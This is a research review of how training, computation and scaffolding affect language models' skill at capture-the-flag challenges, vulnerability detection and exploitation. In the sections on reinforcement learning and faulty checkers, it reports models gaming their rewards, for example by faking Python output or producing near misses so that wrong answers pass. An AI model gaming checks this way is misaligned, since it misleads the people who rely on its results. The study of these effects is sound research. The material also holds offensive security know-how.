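Researchers outside the large companies can use open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to run a comparison that commercial releases don't allow. They train copies of one model in different ways and give every copy the same test. Because the copies start out identical, any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from the training. The drawback is that the models in these experiments mostly have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

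The experiments also test two different skills. In some, the model works through a whole task with tools, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. In others, it reads a single function and classifies it as vulnerable or not, without running any code.

### Learning from capture-the-flag exercises

In capture-the-flag contests, contestants solve a challenge by finding a hidden string, and they often publish write-ups of their solutions. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 of these write-ups into training data without running any of the challenges. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and typed commands. Another copy, which could see the write-up and the hidden string, made up the computer's replies and gave a hint when the first copy got stuck. *Cyber-Zero* kept 9,464 attempts that ended with the right string.

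They then fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on these attempts. The test had 323 challenges from three collections, at school, university and professional level. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 71 of them (22.0%) before fine-tuning and 108 (33.4%) afterwards. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by about 10 and 9 percentage points. The training data left out write-ups from the contests used in the test, so the models didn't simply learn the answers from them.

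In a second experiment, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used real challenges instead of simulated ones. Two existing models solved 274 of 658 challenges, and the researchers used 486 of their successful attempts as training data. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on these attempts solved 103 of the 323 test challenges, only five fewer than the Cyber-Zero version, which had about twenty times as many examples.

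Training on an attempt at a real challenge therefore seems to improve a model much more than training on a simulated one. After training on a tenth of the simulated challenges, or roughly 950 attempts, the 14-billion-parameter version solved 58.2% of the school-level test, slightly less than before training. After training on the 486 real attempts, it solved 71.4%. The two sets of training data also came from different challenges and partly from different models, so the comparison is rough.

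Both of the largest trained models slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3, which had produced much of their training data and solved 30.3% of the same test. They could surpass it because they learned only from its successes and because it had help when producing the data. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the models that produced the data could read human contestants' write-ups for some of the challenges, with the answers removed, so some of the trained models' skill came indirectly from those contestants. Across six models, such hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217.

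In both experiments, the training attempts used the same scaffold format as the tests, so the models may have improved partly by learning how to issue commands in it. Neither experiment's main comparison includes a copy of the model trained on successful attempts at ordinary computing tasks in the same scaffold, which would show how much of the gain came from the security content.

### Does practice in programming transfer?

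Zhuo and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had fine-tuned on software engineering tasks such as fixing bugs in real projects. Both solved fewer capture-the-flag challenges than Qwen2.5 models of the same size without the extra training. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for the Qwen2.5 model, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved none, compared with 10.8%. These results suggest that learning to repair ordinary code did not teach the models to find and exploit flaws.

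*Cyber-Zero* concludes that skill at debugging doesn't transfer to security, but its results don't fully support this. The smaller model failed because it no longer followed instructions properly. After the same security training, the repair models almost caught up. The two 7-billion-parameter models scored 16.7% and 16.8%, and the two larger ones 26.3% and 27.9%. A short round of fine-tuning would hardly have restored the underlying skills so completely if repair training had removed them. Repair training had probably made the models too used to one kind of task. Still, it didn't give them a head start in security.

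The papers also disagree about which model was used for comparison. *Cyber-Zero* describes it as the general version of Qwen2.5, but the CTF-Dojo paper lists the same scores under the coding version, from which SWE-agent-LM was made. If the second label is right, the comparison better isolates the effect of repair training.

Models fine-tuned for code repair also did badly on CyberGym. The training was narrow in both cases, so neither result is much evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning on repair tasks, as in SWE-RL, or of the broad programming practice that a large commercial model gets.

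Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, mixed worked solutions to maths, coding and science problems into the training data for a model that was learning to recognise vulnerable code. This didn't help, nor did adding only the coding problems. They suspect that the model had already seen plenty of similar material in pre-training. If so, the experiment shows only that a little more general coding data doesn't help a model that has already trained on a lot of it, and general coding may still matter.

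These studies tested their trained models on security tasks, so they can't show whether skills transfer in the other direction, from security training to ordinary programming. Running a coding test before and after the training would be an easy way to find out.

### Judging one function at a time

Much of the research on training models for security uses a simpler task. For the chat server, the model would receive the function that copies the nickname and answer "vulnerable" or "safe". It wouldn't need to search a project or build an input.

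Researchers usually score this task with two measures. Precision is the share of the functions the model calls vulnerable that really are, and recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that it catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, a model that calls every function vulnerable has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%. A model can therefore have an F1 score in the sixties without having learned to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

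*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training the same small models to detect vulnerabilities, using versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each function, a larger model wrote a sound explanation of the correct answer and a plausible explanation of the wrong one. One copy of each small model learned to give only the answer. Another learned to write the sound explanations. A third also learned to prefer the sound explanation to the misleading one, through ORPO, a method that trains on fixed pairs of answers.

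Preference training, which used both sound explanations and convincing but wrong ones, worked best. On C functions, the 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 73.9% when trained to give only the answer, 71.3% when trained on sound explanations and 76.8% with preference training. On Java functions, the scores were 81.7%, 82.3% and 87.5%. The contrast between sound and wrong explanations seems to help, though preference training scored only 3 to 6 points higher than answer-only training.

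Improvements look much larger in comparisons with the untrained models. On Java, the F1 score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 14.6% to 87.5%, while that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 68.0% to 85.5%. Much of the difference between these gains comes from how the untrained models classified code. The larger one scored so low because it labeled almost everything safe, while the smaller one scored higher because it labeled almost everything vulnerable.

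Model size also made little difference after training. The smallest model scored 75.6% on the C functions, just over one percentage point below a model fourteen times as large. One would expect a larger gap if the task required a deep understanding of programs, so the small models may have found easier ways to guess the answer.

Nie and colleagues wanted to train a model that reasons about what a program does instead of matching patterns. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the reasoning of two larger "teacher" models, a method called distillation. Each teacher attempted every example eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest reasoning that led to the right answer. When every attempt failed, they gave the teachers written advice about that type of flaw and had them try again, which produced about 30% more usable data.

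The resulting model had a higher F1 score than both of its teachers and two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A copy trained to answer without reasoning did worse, especially on types of flaw that weren't in the training data. This is fairly good evidence that practice in reasoning about flaws helps a model recognise unfamiliar ones.

The trained model also did well on Java, although its training examples were in Python, C and C++. But the Java test came from Juliet, a collection of prepared test programs that also supplied some of the C and C++ training examples. If Juliet's programs follow similar patterns in each language, transfer to its Java programs would be easier than transfer to a real Java project.

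### Why detection datasets mislead

A common way to collect vulnerable functions is to label every function changed in a commit that fixed a vulnerability as vulnerable. Suppose the commit that adds the chat server's length check also tidies the function that writes the log. Both functions would be labeled vulnerable, although only one had a flaw.

Weyssow and colleagues gathered estimates of how often the labels in well-known datasets are correct: 25% for BigVul, 51.7% for CVEFixes, 60% for DiverseVul and 92% for PrimeVul. If only a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, a perfect detector will appear to miss the rest, and a model that has only learned which functions developers tend to edit could score higher.

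PrimeVul's labels are much more accurate, but the model that Nie and colleagues trained on the original PrimeVul data still performed poorly. Some labels were wrong, and some functions couldn't be judged without the surrounding code. For example, a function that copies a nickname without checking its length is safe if every function that calls it has already checked, but a model given only that one function can't determine whether they have.

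Relabelling can remove many of the errors. Weyssow's team had GPT-4o rate how directly each function was responsible for the vulnerability and kept only the functions it rated highest. For JavaScript, that left 1,093 of 4,187 candidates. Human reviewers then checked a sample of 100 functions across all five languages, and at least two of the three reviewers accepted 93 of them.

A model trained on correct labels can still rely on surface cues. Nie's team first used only repaired functions as examples of safe code. A repaired function often differs from the vulnerable one by a single added check, so the model could learn that functions with such a check are safe without understanding what the check does. The researchers therefore added ordinary functions that had never been vulnerable. They also replaced names that gave away the answer in the Juliet programs.

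Repaired functions are still useful as safe examples, but it is a mistake to use no others. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) found that training a model on each vulnerable function together with its repaired version helps it learn the small but important differences between them.

Duplicates can raise scores too, because a model can remember code that appears in both the training data and the test. To prevent this, Nie's team removed examples that shared a run of 20 tokens with the test set. This catches copied code, but not the same function written differently.

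Most tests also contain a far higher proportion of vulnerable code than real projects do. When Weyssow's team included ten safe Java functions for each vulnerable one, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's F1 score fell to 39.2%, less than half its score on the balanced test. The balanced results imply that the model wrongly flags about 24% of safe functions. In a project with 3,000 functions, five of them vulnerable, it would probably catch four or five of the vulnerable ones and raise about 700 false alarms.

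### From one function to a whole project

Nie's team also built an agent that checks every function an outsider's input can reach. For each one, the agent gives the model some of the code that leads to it and lets the model look up other functions by name. The researchers trained their model further on recordings of o3 doing this work, then tested it on five projects DARPA had prepared for a security contest.

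The test counted a flaw as found if the model flagged at least one of the functions that the official patch changed. This rule inflates the score of a model that flags a lot of code. In FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. A model that flagged the same share at random would get credit for 55% of the flaws whose patch changed one function and 80% of those whose patch changed two.

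The trained model found roughly as many flaws as the commercial models run in the same agent, and it had the lowest rate of false alarms. It did less well on the web server Nginx, where the commercial models' answers seemed to draw on details of the code that weren't in their input. Nie and colleagues suggest that Nginx may have been in the commercial models' training data.

This experiment is closer to real vulnerability research than the tests on single functions, but it is less well controlled. The comparison doesn't include the original Qwen2.5 model in the same agent, so it can't separate the effect of the training from that of the agent. The agent also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects, so the approach works on real code.

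### Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training methods. They gave their models C and C++ functions along with related code, such as the functions these call, and tried fine-tuning, two kinds of preference training and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO worked best and beat earlier models built for detecting vulnerabilities. One likely reason it beat preference training is that it uses the model's latest attempts and so corrects its current mistakes, while the examples in preference training stay the same as the model improves.

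When Li's team rewarded the model only for correctly answering "vulnerable" or "safe", the model learned to exploit the reward. Results improved when another language model judged whether the explanation identified the real cause of the flaw. A separate checklist for each example made training even more efficient, but the checklists took a lot of work and computation to prepare.

Nie's team got the opposite result when they applied GRPO to their distilled model. It performed worse and labeled vulnerable functions as safe far more often. They attribute this to the reward, which gave full credit for a "vulnerable" answer only if the model also named the correct type of flaw. A "safe" answer required no further detail, so it was easier to give.

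They may have made this worse by training only on cases that the teachers had failed to solve, which a small model would rarely get right. Li's team found that selecting examples by difficulty removed much of the data and hurt performance. The two studies are therefore compatible. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's judgement of code, but a poor reward or a badly chosen set of examples can cancel the benefit.

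Li's team found that more fine-tuning consistently helped later preference training, but too much limited the gains from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model became so used to the worked examples that it explored less, and its attempts were too similar for GRPO, which relies on differences between them. *Mastermind* describes using fine-tuning more narrowly before GRPO, to teach a model that plans attacks on known flaws to change its strategy after feedback.

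How researchers produce the worked examples also matters. A teacher model that is given the answer can make up reasons for it. Li's team got better results by having the teacher solve each case without the answer and discarding failed attempts. In *R2Vul*, the teacher was given the answer before it wrote the explanations, which may be one reason plain fine-tuning did relatively badly in that study.

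### What happens when the checker is wrong

Security tasks often have imperfect checks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how errors in these checks affect reinforcement learning. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can easily calculate the right answer, and deliberately built errors into the check.

Random errors in the check's verdicts delayed learning, but at moderate error rates the models ended up about as good as those trained with a perfect check. The same happened when the check always rejected correct answers in a certain format. The models learned to avoid that format and kept improving.

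Consistently accepting wrong answers harmed training more. In one run, the check accepted answers close to the correct one. By about step 50, the model had learned to produce near misses, and nearly every wrong answer passed. Since almost all attempts earned the same reward, the model had little left to learn from and stopped improving.

In another run, the check accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model started writing Python-like code and making up the output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of normal reasoning, so its accuracy levelled off but didn't collapse. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would follow.

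A security check that accepts any crash would probably do more harm than one that sometimes rejects a correct input, because a model could keep earning the reward by triggering easy, unrelated bugs.

This supports the strict check in *MiMo-V2.6*, which requires the right type of crash in the right function. The check might reject an input that triggers the intended flaw but crashes the program elsewhere, though that would be the less harmful mistake. Xiaomi's researchers also take the task description from the same sanitizer report as the check, so that the two always match. They criticise CyberGym for descriptions that are wrong or too broad, such as one that mentions only a buffer overflow in a particular library.

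Xiaomi's researchers decided against using a language model as the judge because its verdicts were inconsistent. The arithmetic experiments suggest that inconsistency is less of a problem than a judge that can be fooled the same way every time. Li's team got good results with a language model as judge, but the scores depended on which model did the judging. A model trained for long enough could learn to write explanations tailored to its particular judge.

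### Does reinforcement learning create ability or make it more reliable?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Some think it mainly makes the model more likely to use methods it already knows, so the model could have solved the same problems before reinforcement learning if it had enough attempts. Others think it can produce methods that the original model would practically never have used.

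*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The researchers generated thousands of code-breaking puzzles and trained the model on the easy ones. The model earned 1 point for finding the correct hidden string and smaller amounts for a properly written answer, a valid request to run code, and code that ran without errors. The paper reports that pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, rose from 35% to 88% on new puzzles. It also mentions gains of 80 percentage points in some training runs, so the improvement is large but its exact size is unclear.

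Some of this improvement clearly came from ability the model already had. Before training, the model often wrote a program that could have solved the puzzle, then invented an answer instead of running it. The format of its answers became much more consistent during the first 50 of about 250 training steps, and most of the improvement in running code came even earlier. But the share of puzzles it solved rose throughout training, from about 10% to 30%, so the model seems to have learned more than how to present its answers.

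Eight attempts aren't enough to tell the two views apart. If every puzzle were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the untrained copy's pass@8 of 35% would mean a 5% chance of success per attempt, and the trained copy's 88% would mean 23%. With 64 attempts, the untrained copy would solve about 97% of the puzzles. But some puzzles are much harder than others, so it would probably solve fewer. Testing this properly would require giving both copies hundreds of attempts and checking whether the untrained one catches up.

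Zhuo and colleagues compared trained and untrained models over up to five attempts. On the university-level challenges, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% with one attempt and 9.6% with two, while the untrained one solved 2.0% and 3.0%. The trained model stayed ahead through five attempts. But it had learned from another model's successes, so it may have picked up methods it would never have found by itself. We can therefore infer little from this result about reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

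The answer matters for flaws that a model rarely finds, such as the OpenBSD vulnerability that Mythos Preview found over about a thousand runs. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding the flaw. If training raises the chance per run to 1 in 100, a hundred runs give about the same odds, and the cost falls from about $20,000 to $2,000. Someone with a larger budget could have found the same flaw with the older model if the first view is right, but no affordable number of runs would have been enough if the second is.

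Training for reliability could make some flaws harder to find. If it strengthens the approaches that usually work, the model may try unusual ones less often. The flaws that remain in thoroughly searched software may require an unusual approach.

The distinction is less sharp for long tasks. Greater reliability at each step can turn an attack that almost never works into one that works fairly often, as with the six-step exploit discussed earlier. The model can then do something it effectively couldn't do before, even though it has learned no new step.

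### How much do small models reveal about large ones?

The table lists the main experiments for which a starting model and a clear comparison are available. The model had to solve whole challenges in the first three experiments and judge code it was given in the last two.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on 9,464 simulated attempts | 323 capture-the-flag challenges | 22.0% before, 33.4% after |
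| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3, 32 billion | Fine-tuning on 486 real attempts | The same 323 challenges | 22.0% before, 31.9% after |
| *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GRPO, with rewards for the right answer, its format and working code | New puzzles of the same kinds | Pass@8: 35% before, 88% after |
| Weyssow and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Preference training on sound and misleading explanations | C functions, about half of them vulnerable | F1: 71.3% with fine-tuning alone, 76.8% with preferences |
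| Nie and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Fine-tuning on the reasoning of two larger models | Functions in several languages, some with unfamiliar types of flaw | Higher F1 than both teachers |

These experiments show that security training can improve a small model considerably, even with only a few hundred good examples. Gains this large probably don't carry over to frontier models, because small models often start out with problems that large ones have mostly overcome, such as inventing a program's output instead of running it. Fixing such a problem can produce a quick, one-time increase in a model's score.

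Distillation is also less useful for training a frontier model. In four of the five experiments, the small model learned from material that a larger or more capable model had written. The world's best model has no better model to learn from, though it can still learn from human experts and from its own successes.

Reinforcement learning may work better on large models than these experiments suggest. The Llama 3.1 experiment left out harder puzzles because the model almost never solved them and learned to earn the small rewards instead. A stronger model would solve some of those puzzles and could learn from them.

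Within the range tested, the gains don't clearly shrink as models get larger. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the two smaller Qwen3 models each gained 5.6 points and the largest gained 9.9. With the Cyber-Zero data, the largest Qwen3 model also gained the most, but among the Qwen2.5 models the largest gained the least. These results are mixed and come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor basis for predicting gains in much larger models.

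General ability still made a bigger difference than security training in one simple comparison. Zhuo and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model released early in 2025, solved 39.0% of the 323 challenges, more than either of their trained 32-billion-parameter models. Anthropic says Claude's skill at such challenges was a by-product of general training at that time. Security training did, however, give a small model much of that skill.

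## How much a fixed model gains from more computation and better tooling

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym rose from 66.6% to 73.8% without new training. Anthropic published the new score in a footnote to its announcement of Opus 4.7 and said it had updated its scaffold's settings to draw out more of the model's security skill. It didn't list the settings, so the gain could come from longer attempts, more reasoning, different instructions or a combination of these.

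The rise is about 108 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, far too many to be due to chance. It is also large compared with the gains from new models. Opus 4.5 had scored 51%, according to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, so Opus 4.6 first appeared to improve on it by 16 points. The new settings added about 7 more points, almost half the size of that improvement.

Raising Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8% cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16.5 points to 9.3. Anthropic seems to have left Mythos Preview's score at 83.1%, so the true gap under the new settings may be larger. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, which would have looked like a clear improvement on Opus 4.6's original score but is slightly below the revised one, as *Two Red Bars* notes.

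### One known flaw and a hundred runs

An early test by a single researcher is clearer because he published what he changed. Heelan's test, described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), used a flaw he had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw lets the program use a piece of memory after releasing it. The chat server would have the same kind of flaw if it deleted a user's record at logout while another part of the server was still reading it.

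Heelan gave each model about 3,300 lines of code, which was everything it needed to understand the flaw. He told the models which type of flaw to look for and asked them to report nothing rather than guess. They had no tools and couldn't run the code. OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none of 100.

He then increased only the amount of surrounding code, giving o3 about 12,000 lines that covered all the commands the file server accepts instead of just one. It found the same flaw in one of 100 runs.

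The formula for pass@k shows how many runs someone would need for a 90% chance of at least one find. If each run succeeds with probability p, the number of runs k has to satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^k = 0.9, which gives

k = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 28 runs at a rate of 8%, 76 at 3%, and 230 at 1%. If the measured rates were exact, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore match o3 with 2.7 times as many runs.

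These estimates are rough because they rest on so few successes. The table adds the 95% confidence interval for each rate and the number of runs it implies.

| Model and amount of code | Finds in 100 runs | Runs for a 90% chance | Plausible success rates | Runs those rates imply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 28 | 3.5% to 15% | about 14 to 65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 3 | 76 | 0.6% to 8.5% | about 26 to 370 |
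| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 230 | 0.03% to 5.4% | about 40 to 9,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 0 | unknown | 0% to 3.6% | at least 63 |

If o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at finding the flaw, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 versus 3 about one time in five. The drop from 8 to 1 with more code is less likely to be luck, since chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. These results cover only one flaw and one set of instructions, and the models could rank differently on another flaw.

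Repeated runs also produce more wrong reports. With the smaller amount of code, o3 gave a false report in about 28 of 100 runs and reported no flaw in about 66. (Heelan's counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Someone who made 28 runs would expect about two correct reports and eight wrong ones, and would have to read all ten to tell them apart.

While looking through the 100 reports from the larger test, Heelan found one that described a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code for logging off. It was a zero-day, and became the subject of his post. So giving a model more code made it worse at finding the flaw he was counting, but gave it other flaws to find. He put the ratio of useful to useless reports at roughly 1 to 50.

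### Longer attempts

Heelan used more computation by starting new attempts. Computation can also be used to make a single attempt longer, and most of the evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with Irregular, tested agents on security challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

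AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, an average gain of more than 5 points per doubling. The same 50 million tokens would also allow 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If every attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance of success, those attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. In practice, agents often repeat their mistakes, so the attempts are not fully independent.

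On hard tasks, one long attempt probably works better than several short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs, even counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour takes millions. An agent that starts over every 2 million tokens will never finish a task that needs 20 million.

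Large token budgets waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, this cost per success is very high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to stuck agents. AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which is modest for a company or a government.

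The token budget also changes how capable a model appears. AISI estimates how long a security task can be, measured in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, this time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget was doubling every 4.7 months, so the twentyfold increase in budget raised it by as much as about 13 months of new models would.

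AISI found similar behaviour in simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. An earlier comparison of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also reports that progress did not level off.

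None of these are searches for unknown flaws in well-tested software, where there may be nothing left to find even with a longer search. AISI also cautions that more computation mainly helps when an agent can check its own work. On a test of health advice, every model levelled off within its usual budget. More computation should help with searches for memory errors, because the agent can see from a crash that it has succeeded. A longer search for logic flaws, such as one that lets any user rename any other, might just produce more unverified guesses.

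### Reminders and scaffolds in ExploitBench

A model can also waste its budget by stopping too soon or never submitting its work. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and 300 turns to exploit it. Lee and Brumley repeated every test with automatic reminders, which the scaffold sent when a model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and whenever it tried to stop early.

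The effect of the reminders depended on the model. With them, GPT-5.5 gained access to memory inside V8's sandbox on 22 of the 41 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, but about three times as many requests to Google's service also failed, cutting attempts short, so the reminders may not have caused the drop. Mythos Preview rose from 35 to 37 on this step, but took full control of V8 on 16 flaws, down from 18.

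Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws on which Mythos Preview took full control in at least one of its six attempts across the two sets. That is three more than the 18 from the original three attempts.

OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, helped GPT-5.5 almost as much as the reminders had. The model gained memory access inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. It also took full control once, but on a flaw where it had already reached the preceding step in the plain scaffold. Cheng and colleagues count two full exploits. Mythos Preview achieved 18 in the plain scaffold, so Codex CLI closed very little of the gap between the two models.

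More turns might not have closed the gap either. Lee and Brumley note that the weaker models didn't typically fail by running out of turns. Many stopped making progress with plenty left, while Mythos Preview usually had a complete exploit between turns 110 and 200. This may still be consistent with AISI's finding that larger budgets keep helping, because AISI increased its budgets by a factor of 20 or more, and a model that stalls at turn 200 of 300 has only 100 turns left to recover. The test doesn't show whether the weaker models would have recovered with 6,000 turns, 20 times the limit.

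Tools and guidance can also give a model a different way to search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how security engineer Andrew MacPherson used the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a recently repaired flaw in React, a library for building web pages. Asking the model directly failed, as did repeated attempts with different prompts. He then had it set up a test copy of the software, consider where outside data could get in, and run a fuzzer. Within a week, this turned up several previously unknown flaws. The model stayed the same, but MacPherson chose the steps and also used other coding agents, so it isn't clear how much the model contributed.

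### AISLE's argument that the system matters more

Some people go further and argue that the choice of model is secondary. A few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort claimed in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system.

Fort divides the work into choosing which code to examine, spotting what is wrong with it, separating real flaws from false alarms and writing a repair. A very capable model may do each job better, but it costs too much to run on all the code, while a cheap model can read everything. He therefore expects a thousand adequate models to find more flaws than one excellent model that has to guess where to look.

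As evidence, Fort showed small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised with Mythos Preview. The best known was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. It closely resembles the chat server's missing length check, because the program copies data from the network into a 128-byte slot without checking that it fits. All eight models he tested spotted the flaw with a single request, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

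The models differed much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, which depends on very large numbers wrapping around to negative ones. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

### Finding a flaw without being shown where it is

An obvious objection to Fort's tests is that he had already done the hardest part by giving each model the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and telling it that the length came from the network. Antirez, who created the database Redis, replied that this is a different task from searching a codebase, and that small models wouldn't find everything a large one would if a large search were split into such pieces. Fort had acknowledged that the tests were narrower than a full search and that their results were an upper bound on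 what the models would do without help.

False alarms strengthen the objection. After publication, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. They flagged the vulnerable function in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* argued that the test gave the models a single function to judge, while the real job is to find the vulnerable one among many.

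If a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the safe functions in the 3,000-function project described earlier, it would raise almost 2,000 false alarms. The real number should be lower, because ordinary functions are probably easier to recognize as safe than one that looks almost exactly like a known flaw, but even 200 false alarms would be a lot to check.

Fort answered with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. It used a simple scanner that reads every file in a project separately. In the first of three stages, a model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model looks for flaws, and in several further rounds it tries to reject each finding. The model can search the project for text but can't run any code. Fort mostly used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time.

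Six models in this scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable file and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, had flagged the repaired function every time in the earlier test but never did in the scanner. It also missed the real flaw once, which it hadn't done before. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the drop in false alarms is mostly due to the extra stages.

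The scanner then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-confidence findings with the help of more capable coding assistants, and several were real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed one in the same networking code, and its security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. Model use for all of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

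This answers the complaint that small models need someone to point them to the right function, but it is much weaker evidence that they find as many flaws as a large model. Nobody knows how many flaws the scan missed, and nobody ran a frontier model on the same files in the same scanner. Fort also tested the simple scanner on 15 flaws in the OpenSSL encryption library that AISLE had found with its full commercial system. It reliably caught only a handful, and he expects it to miss most of the rest.

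The model made a difference even on the OpenSSL flaw that he picked because the scanner handled it best. GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, while its two smaller versions each found it once.

### An independent rerun

The blogger clearbluejar, who teaches a course on building such systems, repeated Fort's experiment with two open models in *System Over Model, Tested*. The scanner ran on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Gemma 4 31B returned 30 findings, but only one was a real bug, and it wasn't that flaw. GPT-OSS-20b returned 21 findings and also missed the flaw.

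Gemma missed the flaw in its first run, when it hallucinated a nonexistent length check, but caught it every time when clearbluejar ran it on the vulnerable file another 17 times. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the checks in 11 of 14 further tries. As with Heelan's results, a single run was weak evidence of what the model could do.

Repetition didn't remove the false alarms, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In a separate check, the new stage kept the known flaw in all five runs. However, clearbluejar designed the stage after seeing which findings were false, so it could do worse on a new project, where it might also discard real flaws.

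Better models may need fewer of these stages. antirez reports finding many bugs in Redis with three prompts and a few short scripts, after weaker models had failed at the same job. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 search open-source projects using ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, without special instructions or a purpose-built scaffold. A strong model can trace a finding back to an attacker without the program that a weak one needs to make it take that step.

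AISLE later claimed that expensive models "can't match the thoroughness of well-designed cybersecurity systems", in a post that ended by inviting readers to try its product. The experiments don't support a claim that strong. They show that a good system makes weak models useful, but the same system could also use a strong model.

### A change of use compared with a change of model

Several of these tests varied both the model and how people used it, so we can compare the gains from each.

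| Test | Same model, different use | Different model, similar use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Opus 4.6 with new settings: 66.6% to 73.8% | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview: 73.8% to 83.1% |
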